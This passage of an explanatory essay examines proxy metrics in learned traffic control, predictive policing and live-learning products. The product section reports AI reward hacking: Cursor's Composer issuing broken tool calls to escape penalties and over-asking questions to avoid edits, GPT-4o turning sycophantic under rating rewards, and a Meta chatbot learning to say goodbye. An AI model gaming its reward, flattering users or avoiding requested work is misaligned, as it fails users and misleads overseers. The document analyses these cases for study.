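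A designer who includes pedestrians in the metric must still decide how much weight to give them. If a second of waiting counts the same for everyone, twelve drivers outweigh three people at the crossing. The junction also needs a way to count pedestrians, because a push button sends the same signal whether one person is waiting or ten.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

Learned policies have also controlled cars on a real motorway. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 modified cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, about sixteen months before the learned speed limits went live on the same road. It aimed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly stops and restarts for no obvious reason and wastes fuel.

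*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central server collected traffic data and sent each car a target speed, and a program in the car then adjusted its cruise control. Human drivers steered. In the Nissans, the program was a reinforcement learner's policy, which set the cruising speed and chose one of three following distances. Engineers trained it in a simulator built from recorded trips on the same motorway, then installed the finished network as a fixed policy.

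The training produced several reward hacks, which Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, document version by version. The first reward was

$$r_t = -c_0 E_t - c_1 a_t^2$$

where *E* is the controlled car's energy use, *a* is its acceleration, and the constants set how much each matters. Both terms are costs, so every further moment of driving lowers the total. The simulated cars learned to crash, which put an end to the penalties, and to leave very large gaps to the car in front.

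The second version added a bonus for every time step and a penalty when the gap became too small or too large. The crashes continued, and most of the resulting policies made fuel economy worse. Some saved energy for the controlled car but not for the traffic as a whole, which Pan and colleagues would call a scope error.

In the third version, the engineers included the energy use of the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it in the reward, and gave the learner a longer time horizon. The crashes stopped, and simulated fuel economy for the whole group rose by 20%. The policy then kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for distance. The fifth version, which was used on the road, also penalised departures from the server's target speed.

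The engineers also found a problem when they tested their low-speed policy on fast, free-flowing traffic. It cut simulated fuel use per mile by 25–29%, mainly by reducing the average speed from about 72 miles per hour to between 47 and 52. The engineers solved this by using a separate policy above 60 miles per hour, which saved almost no fuel in free-flowing traffic but didn't slow it down.

The simulated crashes and the loss of 20 miles per hour were easy to notice. The engineers might not have revised a policy that slowed traffic by only 2%. After feedback from test drivers, they also limited how far the policy could move the speed setting from the car's recent speed.

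The test week left little time to evaluate the system. On Monday more than 80 Nissans ran their ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. More than 80 ran the learned policy on Wednesday, when the central server was offline for about ten minutes, and again on Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all. Only Friday's run had no recorded problems. Jang and colleagues report 100 Nissans that day, but Lee and colleagues describe a fleet of 100 that also included Cadillacs and Toyotas, so the learned policy may have controlled fewer than 100 cars.

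Cameras along 4.2 miles of the motorway recorded the traffic. Cars close behind a controlled car varied less in speed than cars further back, and their estimated fuel consumption was lower. One measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres. These differences are consistent with smoother traffic, but cars near the controlled cars also drove more slowly on average. The fuel estimates are for consumption at each instant, and a slower car can use less fuel per second without using less per mile.

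Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what the traffic would have done without the controlled cars. They considered day-to-day comparisons unreliable because traffic varies so much, and they describe the findings as preliminary. The controlled cars also made up a smaller share of traffic than in the simulations that helped the engineers choose a policy. *CIRCLES*, the project's official report, puts them at more than 2% of local traffic, compared with 4% in those simulations.

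Zhang and colleagues introduced the learned speed limits on the same motorway more gradually. They first fed live sensor data to the policy without letting it control the signs, and refined the system until its choices looked acceptable. US rules allow the speed limit to drop by no more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next, so a 70 sign can be followed by a 60 but not a 50. The reward encouraged smooth reductions, but the policy could still choose an illegal one, so the engineers removed the illegal options.

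### Few failures on record

None of these field trials reports a learned controller that harmed road users while its metric improved. The closest candidate is Nashville, where Gu and Han found longer rush-hour congestion after the signs went live, but their study couldn't separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the rest of the system. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that learned traffic control is safe.

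There have been very few trials. Besides the two in Nashville, the main examples are the signal trials in Greater Manchester and Cambridgeshire. Even if half of all such deployments did harm and somebody noticed every harm, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of seeing none in four trials. Most of the trials were also cautious. The Nashville systems used fixed policies with hand-written limits on their actions, so their record is weak evidence about systems that keep learning after deployment.

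Recent work on traffic signals adds little field evidence. The AI signal pilots of 2025 and 2026 in San Anselmo and Beijing don't appear to involve reinforcement learning, though other cities may be running trials without publishing evaluations. The strongest recent figures come from simulations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports 46.3% less delay than fixed-time signals and 34.4% less than signals that respond to detectors by preset rules. It calls the approach suitable for real-world deployment, but the figures cover only vehicles at one simulated junction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* lists the simplified signal timings used in many studies among the obstacles to using such systems on the street.

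The teams that build these systems usually also evaluate them, mostly by measuring vehicles. If a learned controller on a real motorway began holding cars at a busy ramp, sensors on the main carriageway would record faster traffic, and the change would look like a success in a before-and-after comparison. Drivers on the ramp would know something was wrong, but each might assume the delay was a one-off.

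## What goes wrong when the metric measures crime?

No sensor counts crimes the way a road sensor counts vehicles, so police budgets, targets and forecasts rely on *recorded crime*, the crimes that police write down. As a proxy metric, recorded crime has a weakness that a queue of cars lacks, because the police produce the records themselves and, for some offences, produce more of them wherever they spend more time.

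The best-known crime-forecasting systems are predictors that are periodically retrained on new data, not reinforcement learners. But their forecasts can still influence where officers go, and therefore which crimes appear in the data used for the next forecast.

### From a crime to a record

Before a crime is recorded, a victim or witness has to report it, or an officer has to discover it. Someone then has to write it up, categorise it and attach an address. A change in any of these steps can change the number of recorded crimes even if the amount of crime stays the same.

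Many crime victims never call the police. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a 2019 US government report in which only 41% of violent crime victims had done so. A companion article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), cites an earlier finding that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and better-off ones. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and residents report 60 in one and 40 in the other, the first appears to have 50% more crime even before any patrols go out.

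Patrols affect crime records most for offences that nobody phones in. A householder will usually notice a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby, but drug possession mostly enters the records when an officer finds it. Policing may also discourage people from calling. The Markup mentions a New York study in which more use of force by police in a neighbourhood led to fewer calls to 311, the city's line for matters such as potholes.

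Recording rules also affect crime figures. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, follow an FBI rule that counts only the most serious offence in an incident, so if an intruder kills the owner during a burglary, they count only the murder.

CompStat, a management system that New York's police introduced in 1994, gave precinct commanders a reason to manipulate crime figures, because they had to answer for their latest figures at regular meetings. The system combines a metric with strong pressure to improve it, though it is not a reinforcement learner or a retrained predictor. In a survey that became public in 2010, more than 100 retired senior officers told the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman that this pressure had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some officers described looking up lower prices for stolen goods, because a theft counted as a major crime only if it exceeded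 $1,000. Others described visits to victims to talk them out of filing a complaint. The department maintained that its statistics were reliable.

A reinforcement learner that controlled patrols and was rewarded for lowering recorded crime could keep officers away from the places where they would discover offences. If it were rewarded for the number of crimes officers discover, it would instead keep sending them back to wherever they last found some. Forecasting software can produce this second pattern even without a reward.

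### How patrols feed the next forecast

In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance police have recorded 11 incidents in district A and 10 in district B. Each day the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents, where it finds one incident every two days. After 100 days, police have recorded 61 incidents in A and 10 in B, and A's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 86%. The commander has no reason to doubt the forecast of more crime in A, since patrols there keep finding crime and nobody has looked in B.

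Reports from residents weaken the effect. If people in each district also report one incident a day, the records after 100 days show 161 incidents in A and 110 in the other district, so A's share is 59%. It won't return to 50% because the patrol still goes to A every day.

The most widely studied forecasting product is PredPol, whose maker renamed it Geolitica in 2021. Its method comes from the study of earthquakes and treats each recorded crime as a shock that makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while. The expected crime rate in grid square *r* at time *t* is

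$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where μ is the square's background rate, the sum runs over the earlier incidents recorded there, θ is the average number of further incidents each one adds, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The software refits these values as new records arrive, which makes it a retrained predictor. The formula contains nothing about how an incident came to be recorded.

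In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what this algorithm would do with police data from Oakland, California. They needed an estimate of crime that didn't come from the police, so they chose drug offences. They built a synthetic population matching the city's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents as in the areas outside them.

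Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra policing. Black residents would have experienced this targeting at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity came from the original records, before any feedback. In a further run, they assumed that officers in flagged squares would find 20% more crime and added those incidents to the data. The gap between the forecasts for flagged squares and the rest then kept growing. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows that the feedback loop can happen, but not how large it would be in a real city.

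Lum and Isaac also didn't study a real deployment. The Markup (2021) points out that they used PredPol's published algorithm, not the company's actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that drug crime was the offence for which an independent estimate existed, and that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the same records. She also defended locating drug use at people's homes, since about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. These are good replies on the general point, but they don't settle how strong the feedback loop would be for car theft, which PredPol did forecast and which owners usually report themselves.

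### A model of the loop and a correction

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The update rule, with a row for each colour drawn and a column for each colour added, is

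$$\begin{pmatrix} \lambda_A & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda_B \end{pmatrix}$$

where λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The zeros cause the trouble, because a visit to A never adds anything to what the police know about B.

If the two districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols going to A is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 11 red and 10 black, that share falls between about 42% and 63% two-thirds of the time. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. More data doesn't correct an uneven split, because chance early results determine where the later data comes from.

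If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, though this can take a very long time. If the two districts start with equal records, their combined total must grow about 17-billion-fold before B receives 90% of the patrols. Discarding old records speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with Oakland data and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that uses only recent records. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the district with the most crime. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime, which Ensign and colleagues take as the goal, would have sent it 56.7%.

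Those runs used only incidents that officers discovered. Suppose discovered incidents have weight $w_d$ and residents' reports have weight $w_r$, while *d* and *r* are the rates of each kind. The long-run share *x* of patrols going to A then satisfies an equation equivalent to the one in the paper:

$$x = \frac{w_d\, d_A\, x + w_r\, r_A}{w_d\,\big(d_A\, x + d_B (1-x)\big) + w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}$$

The numerator is the average amount added to A's records each day, and the denominator is the total for both districts. With equal weights and Oakland's estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, *x* comes to about 60%, three percentage points too high. In this model, reports from residents thus reduce a complete failure to a small error, provided that people in both districts are equally willing to call. This is optimistic for drug offences, since few people report them.

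The correction gives less weight to incidents found where a patrol was more likely to go. If a share *p* of patrols goes to A, the police keep an incident discovered in A with probability 1 − *p*, and one discovered in B with probability *p*. The chance of adding a record on a given day is then

$$p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p) \quad\text{for A and}\quad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p \quad\text{for B}$$

and since *p*(1 − *p*) appears in both, the records grow in proportion to actual crime. Suppose 90 patrols out of 100 go to A and 10 go to B, and each has an even chance of finding something. They find 45 incidents in A and 5 in B. Keeping a tenth of the first group and nine-tenths of the second leaves an average of 4.5 from each district. The police could also keep every incident and divide it by the chance of a visit, a standard method in survey statistics, which gives 50 and 50.

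This correction filters the data without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years for each pair of districts. Without it, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right share, and even a large number of residents' reports didn't fully fix the problem. With it, the forecasts fluctuated noisily around the right share.

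To use the filter, a police force would have to change how it records incidents and assigns patrols. The filter applies only to incidents that officers discovered, so the records must show how each one came to light, and the crime reports that Plainfield released don't. The force must also give every district some chance of a visit. In the invented example, the patrol always goes to A, so the filter would discard everything found there, the records would stay at 11 and 10, and the patrol would keep going to A. Ensign and colleagues also assume that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rate, and acknowledge that their solution might fail otherwise.

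Police can avoid the loop by responding to a forecast with something other than a patrol, such as better lighting, which doesn't generate crime reports. In Newark, New Jersey, a forecasting method that relates crime to land use linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose sites for new homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

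### PredPol and LASER in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using PredPol in 2011. Each day the software marked 500-by-500-foot boxes where it expected vehicle thefts or thefts from vehicles in the next 12 hours. Officers drove to these boxes when they had no calls to answer.

In the same year the department started Operation LASER, a programme against gun and gang violence. Analysts mapped gun-related crime, drew boxes around the densest clusters and proposed them as zones for extra patrols over at least nine months. The programme was neither a reinforcement learner nor a trained forecasting model, but it resembled a retrained predictor, except that people did the refitting.

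LASER also listed individuals as "chronic offenders". Under the original rules, a person received 5 points each for gang membership, parole or probation, a past handgun arrest and a violent crime on record, plus 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years. Each area was supposed to keep a list of its 12 highest scorers, whom officers could write to, visit or check for parole violations. In principle this created another feedback loop, because a police contact could raise a person's score and so lead to more contacts.

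The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report in May 2018 and asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. Courthouse News reported that the group argued the tools relied on data gathered through racial profiling. That August the civilian Police Commission ordered the review, and the department suspended the offender lists. The public learned of the suspension only in March 2019.

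The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that staff had entered 637 people in the offender database, 112 of them with zero points. Among the people whose points the database broke down, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime. In two of the eight areas the reviewers visited, staff ignored the points system, and in five they took informal suggestions from officers.

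About 84% of the active "chronic offenders" were Latino or Black, which the Inspector General found roughly similar to the 83% figure for serious violent crime arrests. This comparison can show whether the list was more skewed than the arrests, but not whether the arrests themselves were skewed, because they are also a product of policing.

The department measured its patrols by "dosage", the hours that police vehicles spent in a zone. This was another poor proxy. Just over half of LASER's hours in 2018 came from vehicles that were not in service, and three zones contained police buildings, so cars parked at the station added to the dosage. For PredPol, two tracking systems produced very different totals. The first recorded 3,877 hours in Devonshire and 9 in Harbor, while the second recorded 901 and 373.

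The inputs were so unreliable that the Inspector General could not say whether either programme reduced crime. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell 5% inside LASER zones and 4% in the rest of the same areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six.

The review's analysis of patrol time and crime didn't test for a feedback loop, but some of its figures suggest that any loop from PredPol was weak. In January 2019, 74% of visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute, which left officers little time to discover crimes. The software was also forecasting crimes that victims tend to report themselves.

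The department ended LASER in April 2019. Its spokesman said the data was "inconsistent" and that the department wanted to reassess it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). A police commissioner said such programmes had eroded public trust. Police chief Michel Moore had argued days earlier that the programmes had helped produce the lowest crime rates in years.

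The department used PredPol for another year. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Moore announced changes to it in October 2019 but denied that it unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods. In April 2020 he ended its use immediately, citing the city's finances during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was community organising. The official reason is a little odd, since the Inspector General had noted a year earlier that the department received the software free. But the company may have planned to start charging, and using the forecasts took staff time in any case.

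Both programmes ran for more than seven years, and by the time they ended nobody had established that they worked or how much harm they did.

### The accuracy test in Plainfield

A forecast that sends police to a place is hard to check. If no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. The Markup avoided this problem by studying Plainfield, where the police had bought Geolitica's forecasts but said they never used them to direct patrols. Officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, apparently by coincidence, so the forecasts could have had little effect on which crimes occurred or were recorded.

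The Markup removed those 129 and compared the other 23,631 predictions, made between February and December 2018, with crimes reported to the police. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in its box during its shift of nearly 12 hours. To be generous, the reporters enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet a side. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

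Those percentages make the software look worse than it was. Geolitica issued 80 predictions a day, while Plainfield had 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in 297 days, or about one a day. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of reported crimes that matched a prediction, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. The Markup calls this sort of performance slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it doesn't calculate how many crimes randomly placed boxes would have caught.

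The software could also impress people because it made so many predictions. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised a prediction that fell ten feet from a robbery. With 80 boxes a day, a few such hits were likely. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he didn't know how the sergeant reached his conclusion, and that the department hardly used the software and so dropped it. The first year had cost $20,500.

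The test and the software both rely on reported crime, so both miss crime that goes unreported. The test also covers only one small city. In Elgin, Illinois, where officers also had doubts, the company warned that its product might not work well in places with little crime.

### Evidence in favour of the forecasts

PredPol performed better in a field experiment in three areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, England. Mohler and colleagues published the results in 2015, and the Inspector General summarises them. The experiment compared locations chosen by the software with locations chosen by police analysts, who worked mainly from CompStat data and crime maps. Crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the software's locations as in the analysts'. Patrolling the software's locations cut expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrolling the analysts'.

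This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it includes a realistic alternative. The Los Angeles part covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so the result depends less on what officers happen to discover than a study of drug crime would. But the researchers included founders of the company, and the reduction is modest.

A 2018 paper on the same experiment, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests in Los Angeles. Arrests were more frequent in the locations the software chose, apparently because crime was higher there, but the proportion of minority suspects did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against the claim that the software added bias to what analysts were already doing. It doesn't show that the analysts were unbiased, since they used the same police records, and it is only weak evidence about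 bias that might build up over years of refitting.

The fall in homicides in Newton, the area that first used LASER, is weak evidence that the programme worked. Homicides there fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but one area's homicides over two years are too few to separate a programme's effect from luck. The firm that reported this success had also helped to design the programme and received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 spent on it.

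In 11 US police departments that shared arrest data, The Markup found the same arrest rate in Geolitica's locations whether or not the software had made a prediction there that day. This weakens the arguments of both sides, because forecasts that hardly change what officers do can't prevent much crime or do much to distort the next forecast. But The Markup's earlier investigation of 38 jurisdictions found that predictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, so the software could still have done harm wherever police acted on its predictions.

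### Crime forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. A larger company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Police forces still experiment with crime forecasts. In February 2026 the University of South Florida and police in Sarasota began a pilot to predict crime patterns and help place patrols in real time, according to the Ukrainian news report *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* by 24 Канал.

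Police forecasting has also moved from places to people, although the European Union has banned some forecasts about people. In England, the Avon and Somerset force built at least 23 models, including ones for burglary, missing persons and the risk of becoming a victim of domestic violence. *Predictive Policing*, a German blog post about an investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates, reports that the auditing firm Eticas found low accuracy throughout. One burglary model's accuracy stayed below 10% for three years. The auditors could not find the source code or the list of variables. The force had stopped using its child-exploitation models in 2023 because they were unfit for use, but had no record of why. These were predictive models, not reinforcement learners, and the blog post doesn't establish whether the force refitted them on the results of its own policing.

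The US Border Patrol scans number-plate camera records and flags vehicles whose driving patterns look suspicious, so that officers can stop them. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites a 2025 Associated Press investigation of the programme. In September 2026 Techdirt, citing 404 Media, reported that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime.

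Neither account describes a system that learns from a reward or explains whether the results of the stops go back into the model. If they do, the model could have the same problem as the patrol that never visits district B. Officers would find contraband only in the cars they searched, and the records would contain no evidence about similar drivers the system never flagged.

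## What happened when live products learned from their users?

Public bodies rarely let a reinforcement learner keep learning after deployment. Companies do so more readily, because their users react millions of times a day and engineers can turn each reaction into a reward. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the companies, which choose what to publish.

### Composer's broken tool calls

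Cursor makes a program for writing software, and its agent, Composer, edits a user's code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on its users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is therefore a live learner, though its policy changes in batches. Each version must pass automatic tests for serious declines in quality before release.

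Composer's reward comes from how users respond to its work, and part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. Composer acts by issuing *tool calls*, which are commands to read a file or run a program. The engineers originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. For example, if a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer would succeed at a hard task one time in five, trying earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0.

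Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Questions help when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never went away. Without intervention, its editing rate would have dropped steeply. In both cases users would have lost time and not got the edit they wanted, though the company doesn't estimate how many people were affected.

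A reward of zero for doing nothing isn't always a mistake. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes an earlier live learner at the company, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

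$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the learner stays silent whenever that chance is below 25%. The designers wanted this, because poor suggestions distract people. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely moved (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users were mainly spared suggestions they would have rejected. Composer's users, however, have asked for an edit, so an agent that avoids making one has failed them.

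The company noticed the drop in editing through its own monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate. It fixed the other problem by counting broken tool calls as failures. It doesn't report how it discovered the broken calls or how long either behaviour lasted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to detect, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. This is plausible for broken commands but less convincing for the clarifying questions, since few people would report a polite question as a fault.

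Live training did better in the company's own A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. An agent could also improve the first figure by attempting only easy edits, so the company could not have detected from that figure alone that Composer was avoiding risky ones.

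Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar problems in simulated training. The model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The engineers had to notice each habit before adding further rewards to correct it.

### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, stayed fixed between updates. Each update involved new training, including reinforcement learning on a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

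The updated model became *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. It published no count of people harmed, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, dated 2 May, is more cautious and suggests that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

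Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the flattering reply wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

which means when *w* is more than one-third. Two changes that each raised the ratings' share by 0.2 would leave the honest reply ahead if engineers tested them separately, but would put the flattering reply ahead when combined.

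Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it could have the same bias as the new reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the update.

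The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside summary, reports that users complained the model had become fawning. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem, and the whole episode lasted about five.

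That is fast, but the testers' doubts came before the release, so OpenAI could have avoided the episode. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the true objective, but it still has to be measured.

OpenAI published no figures on how strongly the ratings affected the model, but a similar experiment at Meta produced some. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would give a heart. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on live users.

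| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts therefore taught the chatbot to end conversations. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye on every turn to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

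The 28% rise is also small in absolute terms, because only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The aggressive version received about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while about 2,080 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye".

Han and colleagues had reasons to trust hearts as a proxy. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted changes in the number of hearts also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. But that second result shows only that the researchers could predict the proxy, and none of those ten versions had been optimised for hearts. They found the goodbyes by reading replies and limited the problem by putting less weight on hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

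### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommender in 2012 was closer to a retrained predictor than to a reinforcement learner, but its metric had the same weakness. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) explains that the system recommended videos by how many clicks they received. The company compared this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it.

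Rewarding clicks encouraged video makers to use misleading titles and thumbnails, an example of adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Viewers wasted time opening videos they didn't want to watch. The company recognised the problem itself, but only after a long delay. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, told Business Insider that his team put views first at that time, and the company didn't change this until March 2012.

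YouTube then began to favour *watch time*, the time people spend watching. Views fell by almost 20% in a day, according to Businessworld, and many videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the change also increased the number of people who kept using the site in the long run. The paper draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

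Watch time served YouTube's interests as well as its viewers'. YouTube (2012) noted that households watched several hours of television a day, and that the site had to grow a lot before it could matter as much to them. Watch time was also another engagement metric, which measures what users do rather than whether they are glad they did it. YouTube later acknowledged that people can regret the time they spend watching, and began surveying them on whether a video had been worth it. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that in 2016, four years after the move to watch time, the company had changed the recommender to "focus on satisfaction".

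*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several studies in which questionnaires reflected people's preferences better than their behaviour did. But few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and the real answers was typically only about 0.2.

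Two experiments show how a short test can make the worse system look better. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some measures of quality from the rankings it showed a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Platforms typically run experiments for only one or two weeks before launching a feature, so they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

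Even the longer experiments mostly measured whether people kept using the product, which doesn't show that it was good for them. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking rarely affect well-being or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

Switching off the ranking system also has drawbacks. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered mainly by time. They spent less time on the platforms, but the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary rankings had used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, and without them users lost some protection from those sources.

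### Counting the cost to ordinary users

Meta built one live learner with the inconvenience to users already in its reward. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, describe a bandit that decides what to do about accounts suspected of *scraping*, the automated copying of other people's data. It can leave an account alone, end its session or temporarily disable it, and on Instagram it can also send a code by text message. Its task is to

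$$\min \sum_{e} \text{Abuse}(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e} \text{Cost}_j(e) \le B_j$$

where *e* stands for an account, each cost *j* is a harm to users or an expense, and *B* is the most of that cost the company will accept. In the main experiments, the costs were lost days of activity and days on which users filed bug reports. The system predicts how each action would affect abuse and costs, combines the predictions in a weighted sum and usually picks the best action. It retrains daily, and a separate controller adjusts the weights to keep within the limits.

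Wilson and colleagues compared the system with hand-written rules in trials of about one million accounts on each platform. Scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook. Much of that difference comes from the rules themselves, since Instagram's rule disabled any account whose automation score passed a threshold, while Facebook's rules were more sophisticated.

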